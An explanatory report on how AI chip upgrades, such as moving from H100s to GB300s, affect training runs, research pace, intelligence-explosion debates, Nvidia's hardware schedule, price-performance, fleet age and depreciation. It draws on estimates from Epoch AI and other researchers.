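Once its GB300s work reliably, the developer can also use them to look for better methods. Researchers test a method by training models with it, so a shortage of chips slows algorithmic progress as well as the final training run. If research responds to compute as one recent model assumes, the swap makes the developer's methods improve about 1.6 times as fast at first. Nobody has measured this figure, which could be as low as 1 if only very large experiments contribute to progress, or as high as 2.5 if the rate of progress is proportional to compute.

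### What researchers do with the chips

Suppose a developer tests each new method by training one model with it and one without, each using 1% of the compute of the 100-day training run. In 100 days, the 100,000 H100s can run 50 such comparisons, and the GB300s can run 125. However, if the developer also uses 2.5 times as much compute for its final run and trains each test model with 1% of that larger amount, the GB300s can run only 50.

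Most of a leading developer's research compute goes to work other than the final training runs of the models it releases. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI, which used press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. Epoch AI estimated that the final training runs of OpenAI's released models cost roughly $500 million in total, a tenth of the $5 billion. The rest paid for experiments, basic research, text that models wrote for training other models, and models that OpenAI never released. For GPT-4.5, the largest of the released models, the estimate assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

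Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two Chinese developers, which disclosed their spending when they went public:

| Developer | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
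| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

A developer behind the frontier can copy what worked for others, so it should need fewer experiments. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's doesn't. MiniMax's figure also depends on a rough estimate for its video models and falls to about 12% without them. These are all shares of spending. Experiments account for a smaller share of the computation, because chips sit idle more often during experiments while researchers fix bugs or restart failed jobs.

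Research took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that it took only about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. OpenAI's research compute still grew, because its total compute grew faster than research's share fell. Epoch AI cites a projected $9 billion for 2025.

If the developer with 100,000 chips followed OpenAI's 2024 split, its final runs would get about 7% of the year's compute, equivalent to using the whole fleet for 26 days, so the 100-day run assumed so far is generous. The swap still multiplies the compute for final runs by 2.5, but it adds about nine times as much compute to the rest of the developer's research as to final runs.

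### The research equation

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, describe the pace of research with an equation that economists use for the production of ideas:

> dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

- *A* is the efficiency of the methods, the multiplier in effective compute.
- d*A*/d*t* is the speed at which *A* rises.
- *E* is experiment compute.
- λ expresses how strongly the speed responds to experiment compute. If λ is 1, doubling the compute doubles the speed. If λ is 1/2, doubling it raises the speed only 1.4 times.
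- β expresses how much harder improvements become to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth of *A*, which is proportional to *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β. If β is positive, growth slows as methods get better, unless the developer keeps adding compute.

When experiment compute grows steadily, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ ÷ β times the growth rate of *E*.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes an elasticity of 1/2, which corresponds to λ. It differs slightly from λ because it relates the pace at which capability rises to all research compute, including the compute that trains new models. With an elasticity of 1/2, four times the research compute doubles the pace, and the 2.5-fold upgrade multiplies it by √2.5, or about 1.6. With an elasticity of 1/4, the upgrade would multiply the pace by about 1.26.

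The elasticity makes a large difference in Gan's example of two countries that agree to pause AI development. Both keep installing chips during the pause, so a country that breaks the agreement late can advance faster than one that breaks it early. A country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up if it broke the agreement at the start of the pause, but 5.7 months if it did so two years later, with 16 times the compute.

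The swap's effect over time also depends on β. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) put the growth of both algorithmic efficiency and experiment compute at about threefold a year. That makes λ ÷ β equal to 1, so if λ is 1/2, β is 1/2 too. With these values and a fixed amount of compute, the square root of *A* rises by the same amount every year. Starting from 1, it rises by 0.55 (half of ln 3) a year on the H100s and by 1.6 times that, 0.87, on the GB300s. After one year, *A* is 1.55², or 2.4, on the H100s and 1.87², or 3.5, on the GB300s.

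| Experiment compute | Efficiency of methods after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| H100s, constant | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| GB300s, constant | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| H100s, then growing threefold a year | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| GB300s, then growing threefold a year | 4.7 | 17.3 |

If fleets stay constant, the developer's methods are about 1.5 times as efficient after one year as they would have been without the swap, and 1.7 times after two years. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the first gain is worth a little under two months of progress and the second a little over two months, in addition to the four months from the larger training run. The efficiency gain can eventually reach 2.5-fold, which is worth four months, but that takes many years.

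Whitfill and colleagues assume in this equation that experiment compute is the only input, so more or better researchers cannot speed up progress. They add labour in an appendix. If labour and compute contribute equally and λ is 1/2, the swap alone multiplies the pace by only 1.26.

### Whether AI researchers could do without more chips

AI systems that do researchers' work could start a feedback loop in which they find better methods, and those methods let the same chips run more and better AI researchers. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that this loop could more than offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress would then keep accelerating without more hardware.

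If labour can replace experiments, the loop accelerates when λ exceeds β. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates of λ ÷ β between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI research, based on limited data. Davidson and Houlden think it about 60% likely that an intelligence explosion of this kind would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one.

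The main objection is that someone has to run the experiments. A million AI researchers might propose excellent ideas, but they would all be waiting for the same chips. Tom Davidson states this objection in numbers before answering it, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He uses a standard formula for production with two inputs:

> pace = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

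*K* is compute and *L* is research labour, both set to 1 today, and ρ expresses how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, compute sets a ceiling on the pace, however much labour the developer adds. Raising *K* to 2.5 shows how the swap moves the ceiling:

| ρ | Highest possible pace with today's compute | With 2.5 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times today's | 5 times |
| −0.4 | 6 times | 14 times |
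| −0.2 | 32 times | 80 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times | 2,560 times |
| 0 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

Critics at Epoch AI cited an estimate of how well labour and machines replace each other in US manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of −0.4. At that value, even unlimited AI labour could make research only six times as fast. New chips would also speed up research more as AI researchers improved. Switching to them would multiply the pace by 1.5 with today's labour and by the full 2.5 with unlimited labour.

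Davidson gives several reasons to expect a much higher ceiling in AI research than estimates from manufacturing suggest. Those estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to machines varied about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would multiply AI labour many thousands of times. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if all their colleagues were as good as the best one, and their median answer was six times.

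Better researchers can also get more from each chip by choosing experiments more carefully, stopping unpromising ones early, running smaller tests and writing more efficient code. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability, the developer can run twice as many experiments at that level on the same hardware.

Sceptics can reply that only experiments close to the size of the final training run matter, and that better methods don't increase the number of those. Davidson points out that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years. If the number of these experiments limited algorithmic progress, that progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. This is his best argument, because it uses the history of AI research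 instead of an analogy with factories. But it doesn't rule out that progress would have been faster with more large experiments.

He concludes that ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0, so compute would have little effect on the early stages of an explosion but could stop the later ones. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute rises at least 100,000-fold within a year on unchanged hardware. At the normal rate of 15-fold a year, that increase would take a little over four years.

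### One data set, two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour and compute replace each other. They collected staff numbers, wages, compute prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They then estimated the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a company raises its compute per employee when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute. If the elasticity is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and AI systems doing research could keep speeding up progress without more chips. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the supply of compute limits how much those systems could speed up progress.

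The first version of the estimate uses research compute directly and gives an elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers of 2.58. The second replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, defined as research compute divided by the compute of the company's training runs. It gives −0.10, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero and would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more of these experiments.

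The two versions give different answers from the same history because one uses the price of compute and the other uses the price of an experiment of near-frontier size. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it, which suggests they were using it in place of people. But training runs grew so quickly that an experiment of near-frontier size became more expensive relative to wages. If companies still spent a growing share on such experiments, they presumably couldn't do without them.

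The data aren't enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. In the second version, this assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, although that number is one of the two inputs whose effect they want to measure. An error in the ratio wouldn't matter if it were constant, but the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over the decade.

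The first version's result isn't robust either. Calculating compute prices differently lowers its elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89, just low enough to indicate complements, although Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar.

The two versions also differ on the effect of the swap. In the second, a developer that enlarges its final run in proportion to its new chips can run no more near-frontier experiments than before, like the team that could again make only 50 comparisons. The GB300s then improve its next model but don't speed up its search for methods.

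Evidence that methods depend on scale gives this second version some support. Forethought notes that reinforcement learning seems to work poorly on small models, because a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reinforce its successes, so a small test could miss a valuable method. Large runs also make good methods easier to recognise. At frontier scale, even a badly built Transformer would now clearly beat an LSTM, the older design. But Forethought adds that larger runs might reveal methods that nobody can find today, so the slow progress measured at small scale may not carry over to the future.

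### How strong the feedback loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing between the two versions. They ask how much one additional ECI point raises research effort, a combination of human labour, AI labour and experiment compute. In their model, progress accelerates without additional hardware if

> (λ ÷ β) × (ECI points gained when methods become *e* times as efficient) × (gain in research effort per ECI point) > 1

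They set the first term at 1 and the second at 6.5. The third must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

One estimate of the actual gain compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported working about four times as productively with a recent Claude model. If the earlier model gave them no advantage, productivity rose by about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

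The 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues consider the engineers' figure an overestimate. A survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2 to 4% per point. Labour is also only part of research effort. If it is a third, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort 1.6 times, or 3% per point.

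The threshold is just as uncertain. The Llama models that Ho and colleagues studied imply about 4 ECI points for each *e*-fold gain in efficiency, not 6.5, which raises it. The higher estimates of λ ÷ β lower it:

| λ ÷ β | Threshold at 6.5 ECI points | Threshold at 4 ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15% | 25% |
| 1.2 | 13% | 21% |
| 1.9 | 8% | 13% |

A gain of 9% exceeds the threshold in only one of the six cases, and a gain of 3% exceeds it in none, so the loop probably doesn't sustain itself yet. But Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising and don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

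### What developers report about their agents

Developers now use part of their research compute to run AI agents. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) reported that the share of research compute going to internal coding agents and similar inference had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%, but OpenAI didn't publish its current level. The company's token use for agents had grown about 22-fold. OpenAI cautioned that these figures don't by themselves measure research progress.

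AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very rapid progress, projects that a leading developer would use 5 to 10% of its compute to run automated AI researchers and 35% for their experiments. Even in that scenario, the experiments would need several times as much hardware as the researchers.

Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to company figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its staff, Claude's were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the 2025 models. More code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries, but better decisions could reduce the number of experiments a developer needs.

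Agents have made clear progress in writing efficient code. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61% on an internal test of writing kernels, compared with 29% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. OpenAI also says the model independently made several improvements that got more output from the same hardware. On a test with NanoGPT, a program for training small language models, the model scored only 10%, up from 3%.

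Efficient code can replace only a limited amount of hardware. If a developer's chips run at 40% utilisation, perfect code could raise their output at most 2.5-fold, and that gain could not be repeated. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which AI agents quickly improve the parts of training that are easy to check and overall progress then slows to the pace of the remaining parts.

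### Results that would favour each side

A developer could test directly how far compute limits its research by randomly assigning similar teams different amounts of agent labour and experiment compute. If ten times as many agents with the same experiment budget found hardly any more improvements that held up in large models, compute would be the limit. If they found several times as many, labour could replace much of the compute. Cunningham and colleagues also propose a cheaper method, which is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

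Existing experiments could also supply evidence, since developers know which methods did best in small tests and which of those still helped in the final run. If the methods that did best in small tests usually helped in the final run, and this continues as final runs grow, Davidson's case becomes much stronger. If results often reverse at large scale, that would support the second version of Whitfill and Wu's estimate.

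Because agents are making research labour cheaper, developers' spending offers another way to test whether labour and compute are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, developers should spend a growing share of their research budgets on people and agents combined. If they are complements, that share should fall and the share spent on experiments should rise. OpenAI's 100-fold increase looks like substitution, but the agents may be replacing human work rather than experiments. Distinguishing the two would require several years of data on OpenAI's spending on researchers, agents and experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on what any developer spends to run its research agents.

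## How quickly new chips replace old ones

A new generation of Nvidia chips can make up most purchases within about half a year of its first volume sales, but more than a year passes before a developer uses it to produce a leading model. If the developer with 100,000 H100s has a suitable site, it can expect a better model about 14 months after its GB300s start to arrive. If it has to build the site first, the wait is closer to 33 months.

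### From Blackwell's announcement to its first models

Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024 and began selling it in volume in the last quarter of that year. Epoch AI estimates that the company sold about 200,000 Blackwell chips in that quarter, and 680,000 H100s and H200s. The balance then changed quickly. These are shares of quarterly spending on the chips for which Epoch AI has both sales and prices:

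| Quarter | H100 and H200 | Blackwell | All other chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 71% | 0% | 29% |
| Q4 2024 | 51% | 20% | 29% |
| Q1 2025 | 21% | 47% | 32% |
| Q2 2025 | 14% | 60% | 26% |
| Q3 2025 | 7% | 72% | 22% |
| Q4 2025 | 1% | 79% | 20% |

The H100 took over a little more slowly. Its first recorded sales were in the third quarter of 2022, and it reached 63% of tracked spending three quarters later. Its sales kept growing until the third quarter of 2024, when Nvidia sold about 790,000 of them, and then collapsed as soon as buyers could get Blackwell.

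The first models trained on the new chips came much later than the chips' first sales. According to Nvidia, OpenAI trained GPT-5.2, which it released in December 2025, on a mixture of Hopper and GB200 systems. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, followed in February 2026, and Nvidia says OpenAI trained and served it entirely on GB200 racks. OpenAI also says it designed the model together with these systems, and trained and served it on them, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.3-Codex, A Faster ‘Agentic’ Coding Model Built For Long-Running Work*.

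The word "entirely" comes from Nvidia, though. Developers often start a new model from the parameters of an earlier one, and neither statement rules that out here. If OpenAI did so, some of the training may have run on Hopper chips. At the least, OpenAI had completed a major stage of training on Blackwell by February 2026, 23 months after the announcement and 14 to 16 months after the first volume sales. Another developer may have done so sooner without announcing it.

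### Rubin and Nvidia's yearly schedule

Nvidia launched Rubin in January 2026. The company had recorded no revenue from the chips by the end of its fiscal quarter in July, according to Epoch AI. The server maker Supermicro began shipping Rubin racks in September, as Asianet Newsable's *Super Micro Starts Shipping Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 Racks* reports. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). That was 19% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, close to the share of tracked spending that Blackwell had in its first quarter.

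| | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement or launch | March 2024 | January 2026 |
| First volume sales | October to December 2024 | August to October 2026 |
| Most of tracked spending | April to June 2025 | – |
| First leading model partly trained on it | December 2025 | – |
| First leading model reportedly trained only on it | February 2026 | – |

Both generations took seven to nine months to get from the first row to the second. If Rubin's later steps take as long as Blackwell's, Rubin will account for most spending by early 2027, and the first models trained on it will appear around the end of that year.

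*What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that large cloud companies put their first Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time they needed for Grace Blackwell. The faster setup brings forward the first AI models trained on Rubin by only about a month, because most of the wait between Blackwell's first sales and the first models trained on it came from other steps, such as collecting enough chips for a large run and then training on them.

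Nvidia first sold Blackwell about 27 months after Hopper, and Rubin about 22 months after Blackwell. IT-Online quotes Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, describing an "annual cadence" of new generations, but the schedule is yearly only if it includes improved versions such as the GB300, first sold in the second quarter of 2025. The next improved version, Rubin Ultra, is due in 2027, and the next full generation, Feynman, in 2028. Huang resigned in November 2026. Kerravala expects the roadmap to survive his departure but thinks it is still unclear who will decide on later chips.

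New racks may arrive later than the chips they are meant to hold. Nvidia designed a rack called Kyber to hold 144 of its most advanced chips, and planned to use it for Rubin Ultra. In July 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber would be more than a year late and arrive in 2028. The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* attributes the delay to the midplane, a large circuit board inside the rack that is hard to manufacture. Nvidia had also planned a fallback that joined two current racks, but cancelled it after cloud companies objected to its awkward layout and the burden of operating it. James (2026) writes in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* that this leaves no proven way to link more Rubin Ultra chips than fit in the current rack.

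*PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (Li, 2026) reports that Nvidia denied the delay and said its roadmap had not changed. Days later, Huang promised "giant amounts" of Rubin machines, but *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) points out that he didn't address the reports about Kyber. Nvidia and the reports of a delay could both be right about 2027, since Nvidia could ship Rubin Ultra on time in 72-chip racks. Developers would then get faster chips but no larger group of linked chips, and those who train mixture-of-experts models would lose the most.

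### How much more a dollar buys

Since 2023, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year, with a 90% interval of 36 to 66%. Epoch AI calculates the average for each quarter:

> performance per dollar = sum of (performance × number sold) ÷ sum of (price × number sold)

The sums cover 24 types of chip, and prices are in 2025 dollars. Performance is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the bits in each number, so one 8-bit operation counts as much as two 4-bit ones.

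Average performance per dollar depends on which chips people buy as well as on what the chips can do. Suppose buyers spend $10 billion on H100s and $30 billion on GB300s, which offer 2.33 times as much performance per dollar. The average is twice the H100's. If all buyers switch to GB300s the next year, the average rises by another 17%, although neither chip has changed.

Performance per dollar rose by just 6% a year until mid-2024, because most of the money went to H100s, whose price fell only slowly, from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. It then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell chips replaced them. A steady rate of 49% a year describes this growth badly. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, or only 40% a year. A developer choosing between two chips should therefore compare their actual prices and speeds instead of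 relying on the trend.

Peak speeds also make the newest chips look better than they are. The GB300 scores 60,000 trillion on this measure in 4-bit arithmetic, but only 40,000 trillion in 8-bit. Epoch AI's result for the chip seems to use the 4-bit score, since the 8-bit score would imply a price of $28,000, well below the roughly $37,000 that the same calculation gives for the older GB200. The 4-bit score implies a price of about $42,000 for the GB300.

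For a developer that trains in 8 or 16 bits, the GB300 offers only about 1.55 times as much computing performance per dollar as the H100, instead of 2.33 times. Scoring the GB300 in 8-bit arithmetic would also reduce the growth of the whole series from 2.5-fold to about 2.1-fold. The series leaves out the cost of servers, buildings and electricity, and it doesn't account for memory or how well the software works.

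Supplier margins cause another distortion. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter to October 2026, so only about a quarter of what its customers pay covers the cost of making the products. Epoch AI uses the full price for Nvidia's chips, but for Google's and Amazon's it uses roughly what the two companies pay their manufacturers. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e offers 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100. If one priced the H100 at a quarter of its selling price, the TPU's advantage would shrink to about 1.5 times. (Nvidia's margin covers all its products, so this is only a rough correction.)

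Changes in price can therefore speed up or slow down the series even if the technology stays the same. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has absorbed rising component costs on existing orders and plans new prices for its next fiscal year, which begins in early 2027. Nvidia has not said how large the changes will be, but a 20% increase would cancel more than five months of progress at the 49% rate.

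### Better chips or more money

The cost of frontier training runs has grown 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If each dollar also buys 1.49 times as much, training compute should grow

> 3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2-fold a year

Better chips (a factor of 1.49) and higher spending multiply to give 5.2-fold growth, close to the measured growth of about 5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, better chips account for 24% of the growth (ln 1.49 ÷ ln 5.2) and higher spending for the other 76%. Across the interval for price-performance, the share for chips ranges from 20 to 29%.

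The close agreement between 5.2 and 5 is partly luck, because the series for training compute begins in 2020 and the one for price-performance begins in 2023. Developers have also both used more chips at once and trained for longer, and "spending" covers both changes.

Data centres give a check that doesn't rely on prices. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its *AI data centers* reports that the record for power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If chips had not become more efficient, computing capacity would also have doubled only every ten months. More compute per watt therefore explains about 30% of the growth, and larger sites explain the rest.

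A developer with a fixed budget could increase its compute only as fast as compute per dollar improves. At 49% a year, it would take 2.3 years to get 2.5 times the compute, while the compute used in the largest training runs grows that much in about seven months.

### Fleets stay young by growing

Owners don't need to scrap old chips for new ones to dominate their fleets. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At a constant rate, if buyers get 100 units of compute this year, they got 40 last year, 16 the year before, and so on:

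> 100 + 40 + 16 + 6.4 + … = 167

The last twelve months account for 100 of these 167 units, or 60% of all the compute ever sold. The year before that accounts for 24%, and chips more than three years old account for 6%. Half of all the compute is less than nine months old.

A fast-growing developer has an even younger fleet. OpenAI's grew from 386,000 to 1.7 million H100e during 2025, so at least 77% of its capacity at the end of the year had been added that year. The share is lower when measured by number of chips, because each new chip has the computing power of several old ones.

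A new generation of chips takes longer to make up half of installed compute than half of spending. Blackwell made up most of the spending two quarters after its first volume sales. It provided half of the world's peak compute by mid-2026, about a year and a half after those first sales. It would have reached that share in nine months if buyers had bought no other chips.

The age of the fleet depends mainly on how fast spending grows. If sales of compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, chips sold in the last twelve months would provide a third of total compute, and half of the total would come from chips more than 20 months old. Growth has already slowed once, from about 6-fold in 2023. Epoch AI sees weak signs of further slowing since 2024, but these may only reflect a temporary lull in sales before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive.

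### How long a chip stays useful

Accountants spread the price of a chip over the years they expect it to be useful. Large cloud companies mostly use five or six years for their servers. In 2025, Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing so quickly, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. The investor Michael Burry argued later that year that AI chips remain competitive for only two to three years, and that companies with longer schedules overstate their profits. At $42,000 each, the developer's 100,000 GB300s cost $0.7 billion a year when spread over six years, or $1.4 billion a year over three.

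Recent rental prices support the longer schedules. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that some customers who renewed multiyear rentals of Hopper chips agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. The claim comes from Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, who has an interest in making old chips look valuable, and "up to" gives only the largest increase. But a chip that was losing its usefulness after two or three years would be unlikely to rent for more than before. Observer also quotes the investor Tomasz Tunguz, who says nobody knows how long such high prices will last. The prices reflect a shortage, and if supply caught up with demand, Burry's objection would be much stronger.

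Old chips continue to do a lot of work:

- Colossus 1, a data centre that opened in 2024 with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, belongs to SpaceXAI, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user.
- OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 on GB200s, according to Nvidia, although the GB300 was already on sale.
- Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of Hopper products to China in the quarter to October 2026, four years after the first H100 sales. US export controls have kept newer chips out of that market.

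The cost of electricity alone is rarely reason enough to switch off an old chip. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, an H100 and its share of the server use about 10 cents of electricity an hour, not counting cooling. A GB300 uses about 16 cents but does 2.5 times as much computation. An H100's owner can therefore keep running it profitably at a small fraction of the $1.50 to $3 an hour that Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4.5's training.

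A developer may want to remove working chips when their site can't get more power and it has no other power available. The servers holding the developer's 100,000 H100s draw 128 MW, which is enough for about 66,000 GB300s, and those provide 65% more compute. This is the main case in which new chips replace old ones directly.

Failures also shrink a fleet, but probably slowly. In Meta's Llama 3 training, faults in GPUs and their memory caused about nine interruptions per 100 chips per year. If each had destroyed a chip, 75% of the fleet would have been left after three years and 57% after six. Many chips work again after a restart or repair, so actual losses should be lower.

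The dispute over depreciation matters more for profits than for current capability. At the present rate of growth, the world would lose only about 6% of its compute if every chip stopped working after three years. A short useful life could still affect capability later, because it would make each year of computing more expensive and leave developers with less money for new chips.

### What holds an upgrade up

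A gigawatt data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia releases at least one improved chip in that time, so a developer that wants to install the Feynman chip at a new site in 2028 has to start building in 2026, before it can test the chip. The site then has to serve several generations of chips. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI will use a planned campus in Ohio under 20-year leases, with $105 billion in credit support from Nvidia.

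An existing building may not have enough power or cooling for new chips. Replacing 100,000 H100s with GB300s raises the servers' demand by about 66 MW, and the developer may have to wait for the grid operator or install its own generators. The heat is also more concentrated. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kW, while a GB300 rack draws about 140 kW and needs liquid cooling. A hall built for air-cooled H100 servers may need new pipes, cables and floors before it can hold even one GB300 rack.

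Nvidia says installation takes about six months at a site that already has its power and cooling supply. The company is working with partners on containers that leave the factory with the racks, cables and cooling in place, and it claims these can be working in as little as 14 days. Deliveries are due to begin in early 2027. The containers shorten only the installation, because the site still needs its power and cooling supply first.

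The chips themselves are also scarce. Supermicro received more than $60 billion in new orders in the last quarter of its 2026 fiscal year, and it expects sales of $65 to $72 billion in the whole of the next fiscal year, according to Asianet Newsable. If it can't fill orders faster than that, the last customers in line could wait most of a year.

Memory is one bottleneck. Its share of the component cost of AI chips had grown to nearly two thirds by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly because of multiyear contracts for memory. Nvidia has also signed agreements for packaging, the step that joins a processor and its stacks of memory into one unit. A shortage of memory or packaging delays finished chips even if the processor factory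 has spare capacity.

A developer can avoid some of the wait for Nvidia chips by using another supplier. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. That was twice the compute it shipped in the previous quarter and more than OpenAI's fleet had at the end of 2025. But a developer that switches has to port its software, which can take longer than waiting for Nvidia.

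### When the 100,000 GB300s pay off

The time from the start of the upgrade to a new model depends mostly on whether the developer has somewhere to put the chips:

| Stage | Site ready | New site |
|---|---|---|
| Construction and installation | 6 months | 25 months |
| Testing the chips and porting software | 3 months | 3 months |
| Training run of 100 days | 3 months | 3 months |
| Further training and testing of the model | 2 months | 2 months |
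| Total | about 14 months | about 33 months |

The second column assumes that a site for 100,000 chips takes as long to build as a gigawatt site, and that technicians install the racks during construction. The smaller site may be quicker to build, but it needs many of the same permits and connections. The two months for further training and testing are a guess. Neither column includes time spent waiting in a supplier's queue.

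The six months for installation look realistic, because Colossus 1 grew from 100,000 to 200,000 H100e in less than six months, between September 2024 and February 2025. The total of 14 months is also close to the 14 to 16 months between Blackwell's first volume sales and GPT-5.3-Codex. However, OpenAI was not following this plan and may have lost or saved time at any stage.

The developer could hardly have started before July 2025. Nvidia's sales in the previous quarter, the GB300's first, come to about 220,000 chips at the implied price, so an order for 100,000 would have taken nearly half of the world's supply. Sales rose to about 550,000 in the next quarter. A developer that began installing its chips at a ready site in July 2025 would have released its new model around September 2026, as the first Rubin racks were shipping. A developer that began building its site in July 2025 would release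 the model around April 2028.

Users of the existing model would get faster inference five months earlier in both cases.

These dates are for a developer that keeps its H100s in service until the GB300s work. If it has to remove the H100s first to make room in the same hall, it could lose up to nine months of computing while it installs and tests the new chips. With all 100,000 GB300s running, it would need another six months to make up for the lost work. If the hall has enough power for only 66,000, it would need another 14 months. The developer can reduce the loss by replacing a few rows of servers at a time, but then it has to wait longer before it can use the whole new cluster for one training run.

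## Forecasting the pace of improvement from a hardware schedule

If developers' research compute keeps growing at its recent rate, the length of task that AI systems can complete should double about every four months. If chips stopped improving and spending kept growing, the doubling time would rise to about five months. If spending stayed flat and only chips improved, it would be about 16 months. These figures come from a simple rule that has clearly failed once. Since 2024, task length has grown faster than before, but the growth of training compute has not sped up.

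### Deriving the rule

Whitfill and colleagues derive the rule from their research equation. Research compute here means the compute used for training and experiments, not for serving customers. Growth rates are logarithmic, so a quantity that grows 5-fold a year has a growth rate of ln 5, or 1.61. When two quantities are multiplied, the growth rate of their product is the sum of their growth rates.

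1. A model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, which is training compute times the efficiency of the methods. Let γ be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Then

> growth of horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of efficiency)

2. By the research equation, efficiency ends up growing λ ÷ β times as fast as experiment compute. While compute grows as quickly as it does now, efficiency gets close to that rate within months.
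3. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of research compute, both grow at the same rate as the total, so

> growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of research compute

4. From 2019 to 2025, horizons and research compute both grew at steady rates. With λ ÷ β fixed, γ must have been constant too.

If γ stays constant, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of compute. Halving the growth rate of compute would then double the horizon's doubling time.

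Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ ÷ β at OpenAI. The multiplier is then 0.454 × (1 + 0.95), or 0.89. OpenAI's research compute and its models' horizons grew at nearly the same rate, which fits a multiplier close to 1.

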